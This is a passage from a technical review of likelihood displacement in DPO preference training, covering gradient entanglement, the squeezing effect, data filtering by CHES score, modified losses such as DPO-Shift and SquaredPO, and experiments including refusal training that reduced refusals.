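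A brief surge may still matter, because developers normally train on each pair only once or a few times and could stop during the surge. The surge also depends on the starting model. Without SFT, it disappeared from OLMo-1B but appeared in Gemma-2B, where "Yes" gained 0.40 in seven of ten runs by step 5, before "No" overtook it.

### Which causes are unnecessary

In earlier work, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) linked the fall to limited model capacity and to training on many examples, and Pal and colleagues linked it to pairs of long responses that differ in only a few tokens. The Llama-3-8B result for "Yes" over "No" is evidence that none of these is necessary. An 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity to learn one answer to one prompt, and the two one-token responses have no tokens in common.

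The evidence on SFT is less clear. The runs without it show that training steps can lower a preferred token's probability in a model that has had no SFT on such answers. But in at least five of those six combinations, that probability ended higher than it started, so they are weak evidence that a whole training run can end in displacement without SFT. Yuan's experiments on TL;DR add some support. DPO tended to lower the log probabilities of held-out preferred summaries in versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B without added SFT on the summaries, though these models had already had general instruction tuning.

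Training on other prompts isn't necessary for the fall, but it can make it worse. Razin and colleagues prove that such training can lower the probability of a preferred token (Theorem 8). This can happen when the token is preferred for one prompt and dispreferred for another. It can also happen when the other prompt's pair consists of two other tokens. If the model already gives that pair's preferred token a higher probability than its dispreferred one on the original prompt, training on the pair can shift more probability to the pair's preferred token. Both results assume that the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings, meaning that their inner product is positive. This held for every pair of prompts they checked in the Persona data.

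The theorems allow both the results of the single-token runs and the seemingly conflicting result of Yuan's tweet experiment, where a one-word preferred label gained probability. In that experiment, the gradients for "Positive" and "Negative" had a negative inner product for most of training, which guarantees that a small step raises the preferred label's probability. The inner product can be different for other words and models.

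### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland offered another explanation in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). When training pushes down a response that is already unlikely, the response has little probability left to lose, but the push also raises the scores of all the other tokens, each in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most. They call this the squeezing effect.

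In the example below, the model's most likely token is outside the preference pair. One column shows a downward push on the dispreferred token alone, and another shows a full DPO step of the same strength, with *h* fixed.

| Token | Before | Downward push only | Full DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.523 |
| Preferred | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.407 |
| Other | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
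| Dispreferred | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The downward push lowers the dispreferred token's probability by less than one percentage point but raises the most likely token's by ten points. Most of that gain comes from tokens that the push did not target. If the most likely token were the dispreferred one, a push of the same strength would lower its probability to 0.595 and raise that of every other token. Squeezing is therefore a risk when training pushes down responses that the model would hardly ever write.

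Ren and Sutherland suggested that squeezing causes likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues object that it can't in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, which has a single prompt, one-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding. In that setting, the upward push on the preferred token lowers the other tokens' scores by exactly as much as the downward push on the rejected token raises them, so the two effects cancel and the preferred token becomes more likely.

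That cancellation requires both pushes to act on the same context. In longer responses, they do so only up to the first token that differs. A formula from Ren and Sutherland, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates for a study of models that refuse harmless requests, helps to separate the effects. When a model trains on prompt *x*, its log probabilities for another prompt *x*′ change by approximately

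$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal A(x')\,\mathcal K(x',x)\,\mathcal G(x,y)$$

Here η is the learning rate, and 𝒢 is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores on the training example. The matrix 𝒦 measures how much a parameter change that shifts the scores for *x* also shifts those for *x*′. 𝒜 converts changes in scores into changes in log probability, given that probabilities sum to one.

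For one-token responses to the same prompt, 𝒦 is the same for the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the dispreferred one, so the squeeze cancels. In longer responses, the contexts differ after the responses diverge, so 𝒦 can differ too and some of the squeeze can remain. Razin's objection therefore shows that squeezing isn't a complete explanation, but squeezing may still contribute in ordinary responses.

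DPO reduces its weight on a pair as the margin grows, which limits the downward push, but this reduction is slow when β is small. With β = 0.1, a pair whose margin has grown by 10 still has 54% of its initial weight, even though the dispreferred response has become about 22,000 times less likely relative to the preferred one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, identifies this slow reduction as the problem. It finds that squeezing occurs with "easy negatives", dispreferred responses on which the loss is already small but the downward gradient is still disproportionately large and noisy.

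### Sampled responses and other training methods

If pushing down unlikely responses causes the fall, sampling the responses from the model itself should help. *3D-Properties* tests this in a toy model, a small network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four of the responses are preferred, four are dispreferred, and two never appear in the training pairs. DPO raised the probability of the preferred responses at first, but later in training it fell, and probability moved to the two unseen responses.

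In the toy model, a starting probability of 0.12 represented on-policy responses and 0.02 represented off-policy ones. The decline was mildest when both responses in a pair were on-policy. In that case, the best response's probability peaked at about 0.6, and little probability went to unseen responses. *3D-Properties* explains that an on-policy dispreferred response starts out likely, so training takes longer to make it extremely unlikely. However, the toy model trains on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 passes, which exaggerates the late decline compared with the single pass typical in practice.

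The paper's mathematical argument is less convincing. It shows that as the dispreferred response's probability approaches zero, the loss's derivative with respect to that probability becomes very large, while the derivative for the preferred response vanishes. But this mostly results from differentiating with respect to probabilities. With respect to log probabilities, the two derivatives are always equal in size, as the original DPO gradient shows. The imbalance that matters is in the lengths of the parameter gradients. The paper itself attributes the preferred response's fall to the tokens and patterns the two responses share, which is entanglement again.

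Classical RLHF trains reward models on the same pairs. *3D-Properties* argues that this training avoids these problems because the gradients for the two rewards are balanced. Yuan and colleagues argue that entanglement affects reward models too, but note that this training doesn't directly update the language model, so a fall in both rewards makes no response less likely.

The reinforcement learning that follows can still make responses less likely. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of SFT and DPO to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses from the current model, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. Because it draws new responses at every iteration, it should be less prone than off-policy DPO to pushing down text that the model would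 almost never write. But its updates also affect tokens in other responses, and the strength of the effect varies from token to token. Using the simplified model behind the squeezing analysis, the thesis defines an influence score that can identify harmful tokens before an update. So the mechanism is not unique to DPO, although its effects could be much smaller in a method that keeps sampling from the current model.

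### What "inherent" refers to

These results can support either side of the dispute. Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement "inherent in margin-based objectives", and *3D-Properties* attributes the problems it describes to "inherent features" of DPO's objective. By contrast, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* says squeezing comes from an unregulated gradient on the dispreferred response, "not from an inherent flaw in preference optimization".

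These claims conflict less than they seem to because they are about different things. Yuan's claim is about the coupling between the two responses, which exists whenever a loss depends on the margin and the responses share parameters. This coupling does not always lower the preferred response's likelihood. The vision-language study defends preference optimization in general. Standard DPO does not regulate the downward gradient enough, so someone who thinks the defect belongs to DPO could fully accept the study's diagnosis.

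Razin's theorems can likewise be read as evidence that displacement is inherent or that it is fixable. They cover a family of margin-based losses, which suggests that switching from DPO to another loss in the family would not remove the cause. But they also show that the fall depends on how similarly the model represents the two responses in a pair, which developers can change by choosing different pairs.

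## Whether better data or a changed loss removes the fall

The clearest test of whether the DPO loss alone causes the fall is to keep DPO unmodified and change only the preference pairs. If the fall disappears, the loss alone does not cause it. Changing the loss may also prevent the fall, but someone who thinks the fall is inherent to DPO can reply that the modified method is no longer DPO.

### Ranking pairs by similarity

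Razin and colleagues ran this test on models ranging from OLMo-1B to Llama-3-8B, using 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, 9,691 human comparisons from AlpacaFarm. For each model, they computed every pair's CHES score, which measures how similarly the model represents the two responses. They then took five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each with ordinary DPO. Each run used β = 0.1 and made one pass through its subset, only 16 training steps.

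On UltraFeedback, the results followed the predicted order exactly for every model, with higher-scoring subsets losing more log probability on their preferred responses on average. This log probability fell severely for subsets with high scores and rose for those with low scores. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, with IPO instead of DPO, and with higher and lower learning rates.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs ranked by edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had linked to the fall. The preferred responses gained probability in almost every subset, and the few falls were minor. Edit distance therefore didn't identify the harmful pairs, and neither did the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. Pal and colleagues' explanation could still hold for pairs that differ by only a few tokens, since such pairs may be rare in these datasets. The results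 suggest that in these short runs, unmodified DPO usually raised the probability of preferred responses unless the subset contained unusually many high-scoring pairs.

Under the KL argument, the probability of the preferred responses should fall when the reference model already fits them, so it matters whether SFT came before DPO here. Razin and colleagues describe an SFT stage for their one-token experiments but not for this one, and the models they name are base models. DPO therefore seems to have started without SFT on the preferred responses. If so, the rises refute the claim that DPO always lowers the probability of those responses, but not the narrower claim that it does so after such SFT. The falls would also be better evidence that training can end in displacement without prior SFT than the one-token runs are.

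Response length complicates the result. In high-scoring pairs the dispreferred response was often the longer one, and in low-scoring pairs the preferred response was. To see why, suppose that all the inner products between hidden embeddings have the same positive value *c*, and that the responses have *L*⁺ and *L*⁻ tokens. The CHES score is then

$$cL^+L^- - c(L^+)^2 = cL^+(L^- - L^+)$$

so its sign depends only on which response is longer. Real embeddings vary, but as noted earlier, nearly all of these inner products are positive. Razin and colleagues did not test how well the difference in length alone predicts the fall. If it does nearly as well as CHES, the experiment would still show that the choice of pairs controls the fall, but it would be weaker evidence for their explanation of why.

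Selecting pairs this way also discards a lot of data. The 512 lowest-scoring UltraFeedback pairs were about a tenth of the sample, and in Razin's later experiment on refusals, filtering prevented the fall only when it kept 15% of the pairs or fewer. The subset experiment measured probabilities, not the quality of the models' answers, so it shows that better-chosen pairs can remove the fall but doesn't show that they produce a better model.

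### On-policy pairs

Another way to change the data is to sample both responses from the model itself, and the two explanations of the fall predict different results. If the fall comes from pushing down responses the model would hardly ever write, these on-policy pairs should reduce it, as they did in the toy model in *3D-Properties*. But by the KL argument, on-policy pairs allow only a small rise, because the average log probability of fresh preferred responses can increase by at most log 2.

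Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each of several hundred unsafe prompts from Gemma-2B-IT and, separately, from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They marked refusals as preferred over other responses, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were refusals or neither was. After one pass of DPO, the preferred responses had lost probability in both models, so on-policy data do not prevent displacement.

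A comparison run used off-policy pairs written by a diverse set of other models. Each pair had one refusal and one non-refusal, which human raters had labelled. This time the preferred responses gained probability, which is the opposite of what we would expect if on-policy data were the remedy.

However, the two datasets differed in more than who wrote the responses. Over 70% of the on-policy pairs consisted of two refusals, while every off-policy pair contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. The learning rate was also five times as high for the on-policy data, because Razin and colleagues chose the largest rate that gave stable training on each dataset. The off-policy responses may have gained probability because those in each pair were easier to tell apart, they started out less likely, or the learning rate was lower.

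Under the first of these explanations, on-policy sampling has a practical problem, because a model that nearly always refuses will usually produce two refusals, which tend to have high CHES scores even after adjusting for length. But a clear contrast between the two responses does not always prevent the fall either. Pang's mostly on-policy pairs always set a correct solution against an incorrect one, yet plain DPO still lowered the probability of preferred solutions on GSM8K.

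### Fine-tuning on dispreferred responses first

Ren and Sutherland proposed leaving DPO unchanged but first running SFT on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses. This raises the probability of responses that DPO will soon push down. The proposal follows from their account of squeezing, in which pushing down a response has more harmful side effects when that response is already unlikely.

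In the earlier example of squeezing, pushing down a dispreferred token with probability 0.01 lowered the preferred token's probability from 0.20 to 0.139. Suppose SFT first raises the dispreferred token to 0.20, taking probability from the most likely token (now 0.55) and the other token (now 0.05). The same push then lowers the preferred token's probability from 0.20 to only 0.182.

Ren and Sutherland found that, with this extra SFT, other responses lost probability more slowly during DPO, and the model's own most likely response gained probability more slowly. AI judges also preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained in the usual way. The method therefore seems to weaken squeezing and improve the model, but the other responses still lost probability.

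Some fall may remain because, by the KL argument, SFT can leave preferred responses little room to gain probability. If SFT makes the reference model match an equal mixture of preferred and dispreferred responses, the model gives each preferred response at least half the probability it has under the preferred distribution. The average log probability of preferred responses can then rise by at most log 2, which is very little for a whole response, though perfect SFT on preferred responses alone would leave no room at all.

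### Constraining the pair in C-3DPO

Changes to the loss can address its underspecification directly. DPO fixes only the margin between two probabilities, so Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, an earlier version of the C2-DPO paper, add a second equation:

$$\varphi(\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x))+\varphi(\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x))=\varphi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x))+\varphi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x))$$

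Here φ is any function that always increases or always decreases. The right-hand side never changes, so the two probabilities can't both rise or both fall. If the margin has grown, the preferred response's probability must have risen. Proposition 5.1 proves this for a policy that minimises the loss, provided the best margin is finite.

The choice of φ determines how far each response's probability moves. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, setting φ(*p*) = *p* preserves the sum of the two probabilities and gives 0.0286 and 0.00143. Setting φ(*p*) = log *p* preserves their product instead and gives about 0.063 and 0.0032.

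For long responses, keeping the sum of the two responses' probabilities fixed can leave almost no room for the preferred response's log probability to rise. In the GPT-2 run, the average starting log probabilities were −247.2 for the preferred response and −258.9 for the dispreferred one. For a pair with those values, the preferred response's log probability could rise by less than 0.00001, even if it took all of the dispreferred response's probability. Keeping the product of the two probabilities fixed allows a much larger rise.

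In practice, Asadi and colleagues do not enforce the constraint. They add a penalty to the DPO loss, which in one of the logarithmic versions is

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^2$$

with λ = 0.0002 in the UltraFeedback experiments. They acknowledge that this no longer forces the preferred response to rise. If the two responses lose 2 and 5 units of log probability, as in the first worked example, the penalty is only 0.0098. If they lose 61 and 178, as on average in the GPT-2 run, it is about 11. The penalty therefore barely discourages small falls but makes very large ones costly.

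Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with those of a DPO-trained model on 200 held-out prompts. The logarithmic versions did better than those that keep the total fixed. They also scored higher than DPO, DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions scored from 1 to 10 by an AI judge, and beat DPO again with a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model. On Reddit summaries with GPT-J, the advantage appeared at higher sampling temperatures, where output is more random.

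These experiments measured the quality of the answers, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from preventing the fall. Asadi and colleagues themselves doubt that a higher probability for the preferred answer is always better. They write that the best performance usually came from raising the probability of some unseen answers. This is consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' argument that some displacement is useful.

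### Weakening the downward push in DPO-Shift

*DPO-Shift* makes a smaller change, multiplying the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a number *f* between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)-f\,\hat r(x,y^-)\big)$$

This is ordinary DPO when *f* = 1. With a smaller *f*, lowering both log probabilities by the same amount increases the loss, so the loss no longer depends only on the margin.

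A smaller *f* also weakens the downward push, and its effect follows from the gradient calculation in the previous section. In the example, ‖*a*‖² = 4 for the preferred response, ‖*b*‖² = 9 for the dispreferred response, and ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = 5. A small step at the start of training moves the parameters in the direction *a* − *fb*, which gives the following changes.

| *f* | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Change in margin |
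|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | −3.1 | +2.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

Raising the preferred response's probability therefore reduces the margin. *DPO-Shift* proves in Theorem 2.1 that this trade-off holds for a single step if, in a weighted average over pairs, ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ is positive but smaller than ‖*b*‖². The theorem compares the result with that of a DPO step, not with the starting model. At *f* = 0.9 in the table, for example, the preferred response still loses probability, but less than under DPO.

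The conditions mostly held for a Llama 3-8B model after SFT. On the UltraFeedback test set, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the reduction in the margin appeared for 81.7%. For pairs with a negative inner product, a smaller *f* would slightly reduce the preferred response's likelihood, so in theory *f* should be above 1. But when the researchers used *f* = 1.05 for all pairs, the model soon produced unreadable text.

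DPO-Shift clearly reduces the fall. With *f* = 0.95, the trained model's perplexity on preferred test responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so that mean was about four times as high as under DPO. Even *f* = 0.99 visibly shifted the probabilities of preferred responses, with almost no change in how often the preferred response had the higher implicit reward.

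The benefit to the model is less clear. The table gives MT-Bench scores after training on UltraFeedback.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| *f* = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| *f* = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| *f* = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| *f* = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |

The smallest *f* gave the preferred responses the highest probabilities but the lowest score among these preference-trained models in both columns. The Llama model with *f* = 0.95 had far lower perplexity than the DPO model but a slightly lower MT-Bench score. Including versions that changed *f* during training, 7 of the 16 settings beat DPO for Llama and 3 of 16 for Qwen. The differences were mostly small and followed no clear pattern, so some of the wins may be noise.

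In a separate comparison, an AI judge consistently preferred DPO-Shift to DPO when *f* was close to 1. But the judge's prompt included a reference answer from the dataset and instructions to consider how close each response came to it. That favours a method designed to keep the model close to the preferred responses, so the result may not hold for users who have no reference answer.

### Changing the divergence in SquaredPO

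*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. RLHF uses the KL divergence, which is one of a family of penalties of the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *f* is a function, not the number in DPO-Shift. For the KL divergence, it is *f*(*t*) = *t* log *t*. Because this function has its minimum at *t* ≈ 0.37, the restricted penalty rewards making responses in the dataset less likely. To avoid this, the paper requires *f* to have its minimum at *t* = 1 or above. This condition is necessary but may not be sufficient to prevent the fall.

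SquaredPO uses *f*(*t*) = ½(log *t*)², where *t* is the ratio of a response's current probability to its reference probability. This function is lowest at *t* = 1. The loss has the same form as DPO's, but the implicit reward changes from β log *t* to β(log *t*)/*t*. The paper describes this as DPO with an adaptive β. When the preferred response loses probability, its effective β increases, which should counteract the fall.

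The new formula also makes the loss for a pair shrink much sooner. Suppose β = 0.01, the value in the experiments, and the preferred and dispreferred responses have lost 2 and 6 units of log probability. The DPO loss has then fallen only from 0.693 to 0.673, so the pair still affects training almost as strongly as at the start. The SquaredPO loss is practically zero, and the pair no longer affects training. SquaredPO also limits increases in probability, since the new implicit reward is highest when a response is about 2.7 times as likely as at the start. It therefore tends to keep both responses near their starting probabilities, instead of simply favouring the preferred one.

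The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit TL;DR summaries for four passes. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the difference grew with each pass. The most extreme falls disappeared under SquaredPO.

In this experiment, nearly 100% of falling responses under DPO kept falling in every later pass, but that share depends on the setting. In a second experiment, with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, it was 35.6% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO.

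The researchers measured quality by having GPT-4 compare each trained model's summaries with the starting model's on 512 validation examples. They also tested χPO, an earlier method whose *f* has its minimum at about 0.57, between the minima for DPO and SquaredPO. The table gives win rates against the starting model, in percent.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
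| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 51.8 ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.3 |

After one pass, the three methods were about equal. With more training, DPO became much worse than the starting model and χPO became slightly worse, while SquaredPO stayed level. After two and four passes, their ranking matched the order of their minima, as the theory would suggest, but three methods are too few to establish the link.

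SquaredPO's win rate of 51.0% is barely above even, so its result is better described as avoiding damage than as improving the model. DPO did at least as well when training stopped after one pass, which is a simpler way to avoid the same damage. After one pass, SquaredPO and DPO had length-adjusted win rates of 29.2% and 29.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and scores of 7.924 and 7.925 on MT-Bench. SquaredPO might do better with tuned settings, because the researchers used standard DPO values.

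The win rates also don't establish that the fall caused DPO's decline, because a loss that stops pushing sooner limits every kind of overtraining, including displacement. To separate displacement from the other kinds, an experiment would have to keep the probability of the preferred responses from falling while letting the rest of the model change as much as it does under DPO.

### Changing the training step

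Other methods keep the DPO loss function but change how training uses its gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. This favours flat regions, where small parameter changes don't increase the loss much.

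Their theory explains why this might weaken squeezing. They model the prediction of a single token with a fixed hidden embedding, and break the model's prediction error into directions with different amounts of curvature. In a direction with curvature λ, one step multiplies the error by approximately

$$1-\eta\mu\,(\lambda+\tilde\rho\,\lambda^2)$$

where η is the learning rate, μ is the squared length of the hidden embedding and ρ̃ sets the strength of SAM. A downward push on a dispreferred token acts like a negative learning rate, so the error grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is high. Giving ρ̃ the same sign as the learning rate slows this growth. For example, with ημ = −0.1 and λ = 0.5, the error grows by 5% per step without SAM and by 3.75% with ρ̃ = −0.5. At λ = 0.1, the same setting reduces the growth only from 1% to 0.95%.

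This theoretical model includes only the downward push, so Razin's objection to the squeezing account applies here too. The theory leaves out part of what makes displacement possible in real models, and experiments with real models are better evidence for the method.

Luo and colleagues tracked log probabilities while training GPT-2 on WebGPT Comparisons, a dataset of rated answers to questions, and Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR. They report that in both cases SAM increased the probability of preferred responses, slowed the decline of dispreferred ones and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining probability. The practical version of the method perturbs only the model's output layer, which adds almost no computation. They also report consistent improvements over DPO across several benchmarks with Pythia 2.8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2B-IT. If these results hold more widely, the fall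 depends partly on how training minimises the loss, which developers can change without adding a term for the preferred response.

Gating the gradient is a more direct approach. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, which attributes squeezing to easy negatives, scales down the dispreferred term when that response already has a low probability under the model. This is like DPO-Shift with a separate *f* for each pair, and it weakens the downward push where squeezing is most likely.

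### Twenty variants on GSM8K

Most of these papers compare a new method with DPO and a few alternatives, using the researchers' own code and settings. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested 20 losses, including DPO, in a single framework. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on pairs of the model's own solutions to GSM8K training problems, with five runs per loss. Yuan (2026) cites this comparison as evidence against the practical value of new losses.

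The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of some of the methods. ORPO combines SFT with a preference loss, and SimPO uses a length-adjusted margin without a reference model.

| Method | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| DPO | 49.8 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

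With 19 comparisons against DPO, a few could reach the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05 by chance. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, which gives 0.0026. No method did significantly better than DPO by that standard, and only SimPO did significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains and that developers can safely use the original DPO loss.

The data don't support such a firm conclusion, because five runs per method are too few to detect moderate differences. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, but the usual formula gives only about 20%, even before the correction. With the correction, an effect must exceed three standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, and DPO-Positive's advantage was 1.9. A real gain of four points could therefore easily have missed the threshold.

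A software bug also kept the training data in the same order whatever the random seed, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five runs. The variation between runs may therefore not reflect how much the results depend on data order. Li fixed the bug and retrained some of the methods, including DPO but not DPO-Positive.

Five of the six most accurate methods (ORPO, DPO-Positive, SPPO, Cal-DPO and CPO) add an SFT loss, a penalty when the preferred response's likelihood falls, or a target for its implicit reward. This fits the repair view, but the pattern was noticed after the fact, and APO, which is also designed to control whether each response's likelihood rises or falls, scored below DPO. The comparison measures accuracy, so it does not show whether the better methods prevented the fall.

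Extra training on correct solutions may explain much of the advantage. In Li's main comparison at the same model size, SFT alone reached 54.4%, slightly above both ORPO and DPO-Positive. Pang and colleagues, however, used a 70-billion-parameter model and a different recipe, and found that DPO with an SFT term beat SFT alone by almost eight points on GSM8K.

Model size could account for some of that difference. In Li's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reached 76.4%, DPO reached 83.9%, and SimPO, which was the worst method at the smaller size, came first with 85.8%. Li did not test DPO-Positive at that size, so its four-point lead over DPO might grow, disappear or reverse in a larger model.

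## Whether the fall harms the model

Accuracy scores like Li's measure how well a model works after training, but they don't show whether a fall in the preferred response's probability helped or hurt the model. Knowing that theory predicts a fall, or that developers can prevent it, doesn't establish whether it is harmful. That depends largely on which responses gain the lost probability.

### One answer among many

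A preference dataset usually contains one preferred response per prompt, although many prompts have a vast number of equally good responses. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 good responses, only one of which is in the dataset. If each has probability 0.0005, the model gives a good response half the time. The table shows three ways training could change the probabilities.

| | Good answer in the dataset | Other 999 good answers | Bad answers |
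|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 |
| Benign fall | 0.00005 | 0.89995 | 0.1 |
| Catastrophic fall | 0.00005 | 0.09995 | 0.9 |
| No fall | 0.0005 | 0.0995 | 0.9 |

The benign and catastrophic falls both lower the log probability of the dataset's answer by 2.3, but the model ends up giving good answers 90% of the time after the benign fall and 10% of the time after the catastrophic one. The last row shows that the model can also become much worse when the probability of the dataset's answer stays the same.

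A few unusual tokens can also account for much of a fall. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured how DPO changed the log probability of each token in the responses for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but the token that lost most in a response typically lost about 10. A loss of 10 on one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if every other token keeps its probability. Im and colleagues argue that this explains how DPO can improve a model's answers while making preferred responses less likely. Their explanation works only if what the model writes instead is harmless. Using a synonym is harmless, but dropping the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

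Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether models that assign preferred responses a higher probability also give better answers. They trained Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a third loss at six settings each, and tracked the average log probability per token of held-out preferred responses. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 varied prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other systems.

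The best answers often came from models in the middle of the range, not from those that gave preferred responses the highest likelihood and dispreferred ones the lowest. A curve with a single bend fitted the relationship between likelihood and win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line. Models with somewhat lower likelihoods gave more varied answers, and Shi and colleagues attribute the improvement to this variety. On factual questions, however, answers were more accurate when the likelihood was higher. This fits the narrower version of the repair view, since a factual question has few right answers. The runs also differed in their losses and settings, so the likelihood may not have caused either pattern.

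Shi and colleagues also looked for a sign that the fall has gone too far. They measured the entropy of the ten likeliest next tokens, which is higher when their probabilities are more even. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose at first, as the gap in probability between the preferred response's tokens and the alternatives narrowed. It later fell, which suggests that other tokens had become more likely than the preferred ones. The models' win probability often began to decline at about the same time. Unlike the log probability of the preferred response, this entropy gives some information about where the probability goes.

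### Refusal training that made models refuse less

Safety training makes it easier to tell benign from catastrophic displacement, because a classifier can label each answer as a refusal or not. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. They trained on 85% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and kept the rest for testing. The training used the on-policy pairs described earlier, in which refusals counted as preferred and a reward model broke ties.

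The DPO training had the opposite of its intended effect. On the unsafe training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. In one case, both answers in the training pair were refusals to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but the model wrote the email after training.

The trade-off with helpfulness that is common in safety training can't easily explain this result, because every prompt was unsafe and the researchers made no attempt to keep the models helpful. The reward model's rankings don't explain it either, because choosing the winner at random in tied pairs led to similar results.

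Razin and colleagues blame the preference pairs, because for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, often in nearly the same words. Training on such a pair pushes the probability of one refusal up and the other down, much like "No" and "Never" in the single-token experiments. The models' answers after training show that some of the probability lost by the preferred refusals went to harmful responses.

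When the researchers trained separately on pairs with two refusals and pairs with two non-refusals, both kinds lowered the refusal rate, which complicates this account. A pair of non-refusals contains no preferred refusal that could lose probability, so the damage there must have happened less directly. Training on very similar responses may weaken refusals in general, through the parameters that all responses share.

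### Three remedies compared

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the damage: adding an SFT term to the loss, replacing the models' own answers with responses that human raters had labelled, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The table gives the change in the log probability of preferred responses, averaged over three runs, and the effect on refusals.

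| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled responses | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |

With the filtered pairs, the preferred responses still lost a great deal of probability, yet the models refused more often than before. The probability most likely went to refusals worded differently. For Llama, the fall wasn't clearly smaller than under ordinary DPO, whose results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 22). Filtering seems to have made the displacement harmless without removing it, since a large fall accompanied a collapse in safety with one set of pairs and an improvement with the filtered set.

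Unlike filtering, the SFT term raised the probability of preferred responses, but it increased refusals less. A developer would therefore choose a different remedy depending on whether they measured log probability or refusals. The run with human-labelled responses avoided both problems, but it also differed in its learning rate and in who wrote the responses.

The filter mostly works by finding pairs that contrast a refusal with a non-refusal. A smaller training set could limit the damage by changing the model less, but that can't explain why refusals rose, and the preferred responses' log probability still changed a lot.

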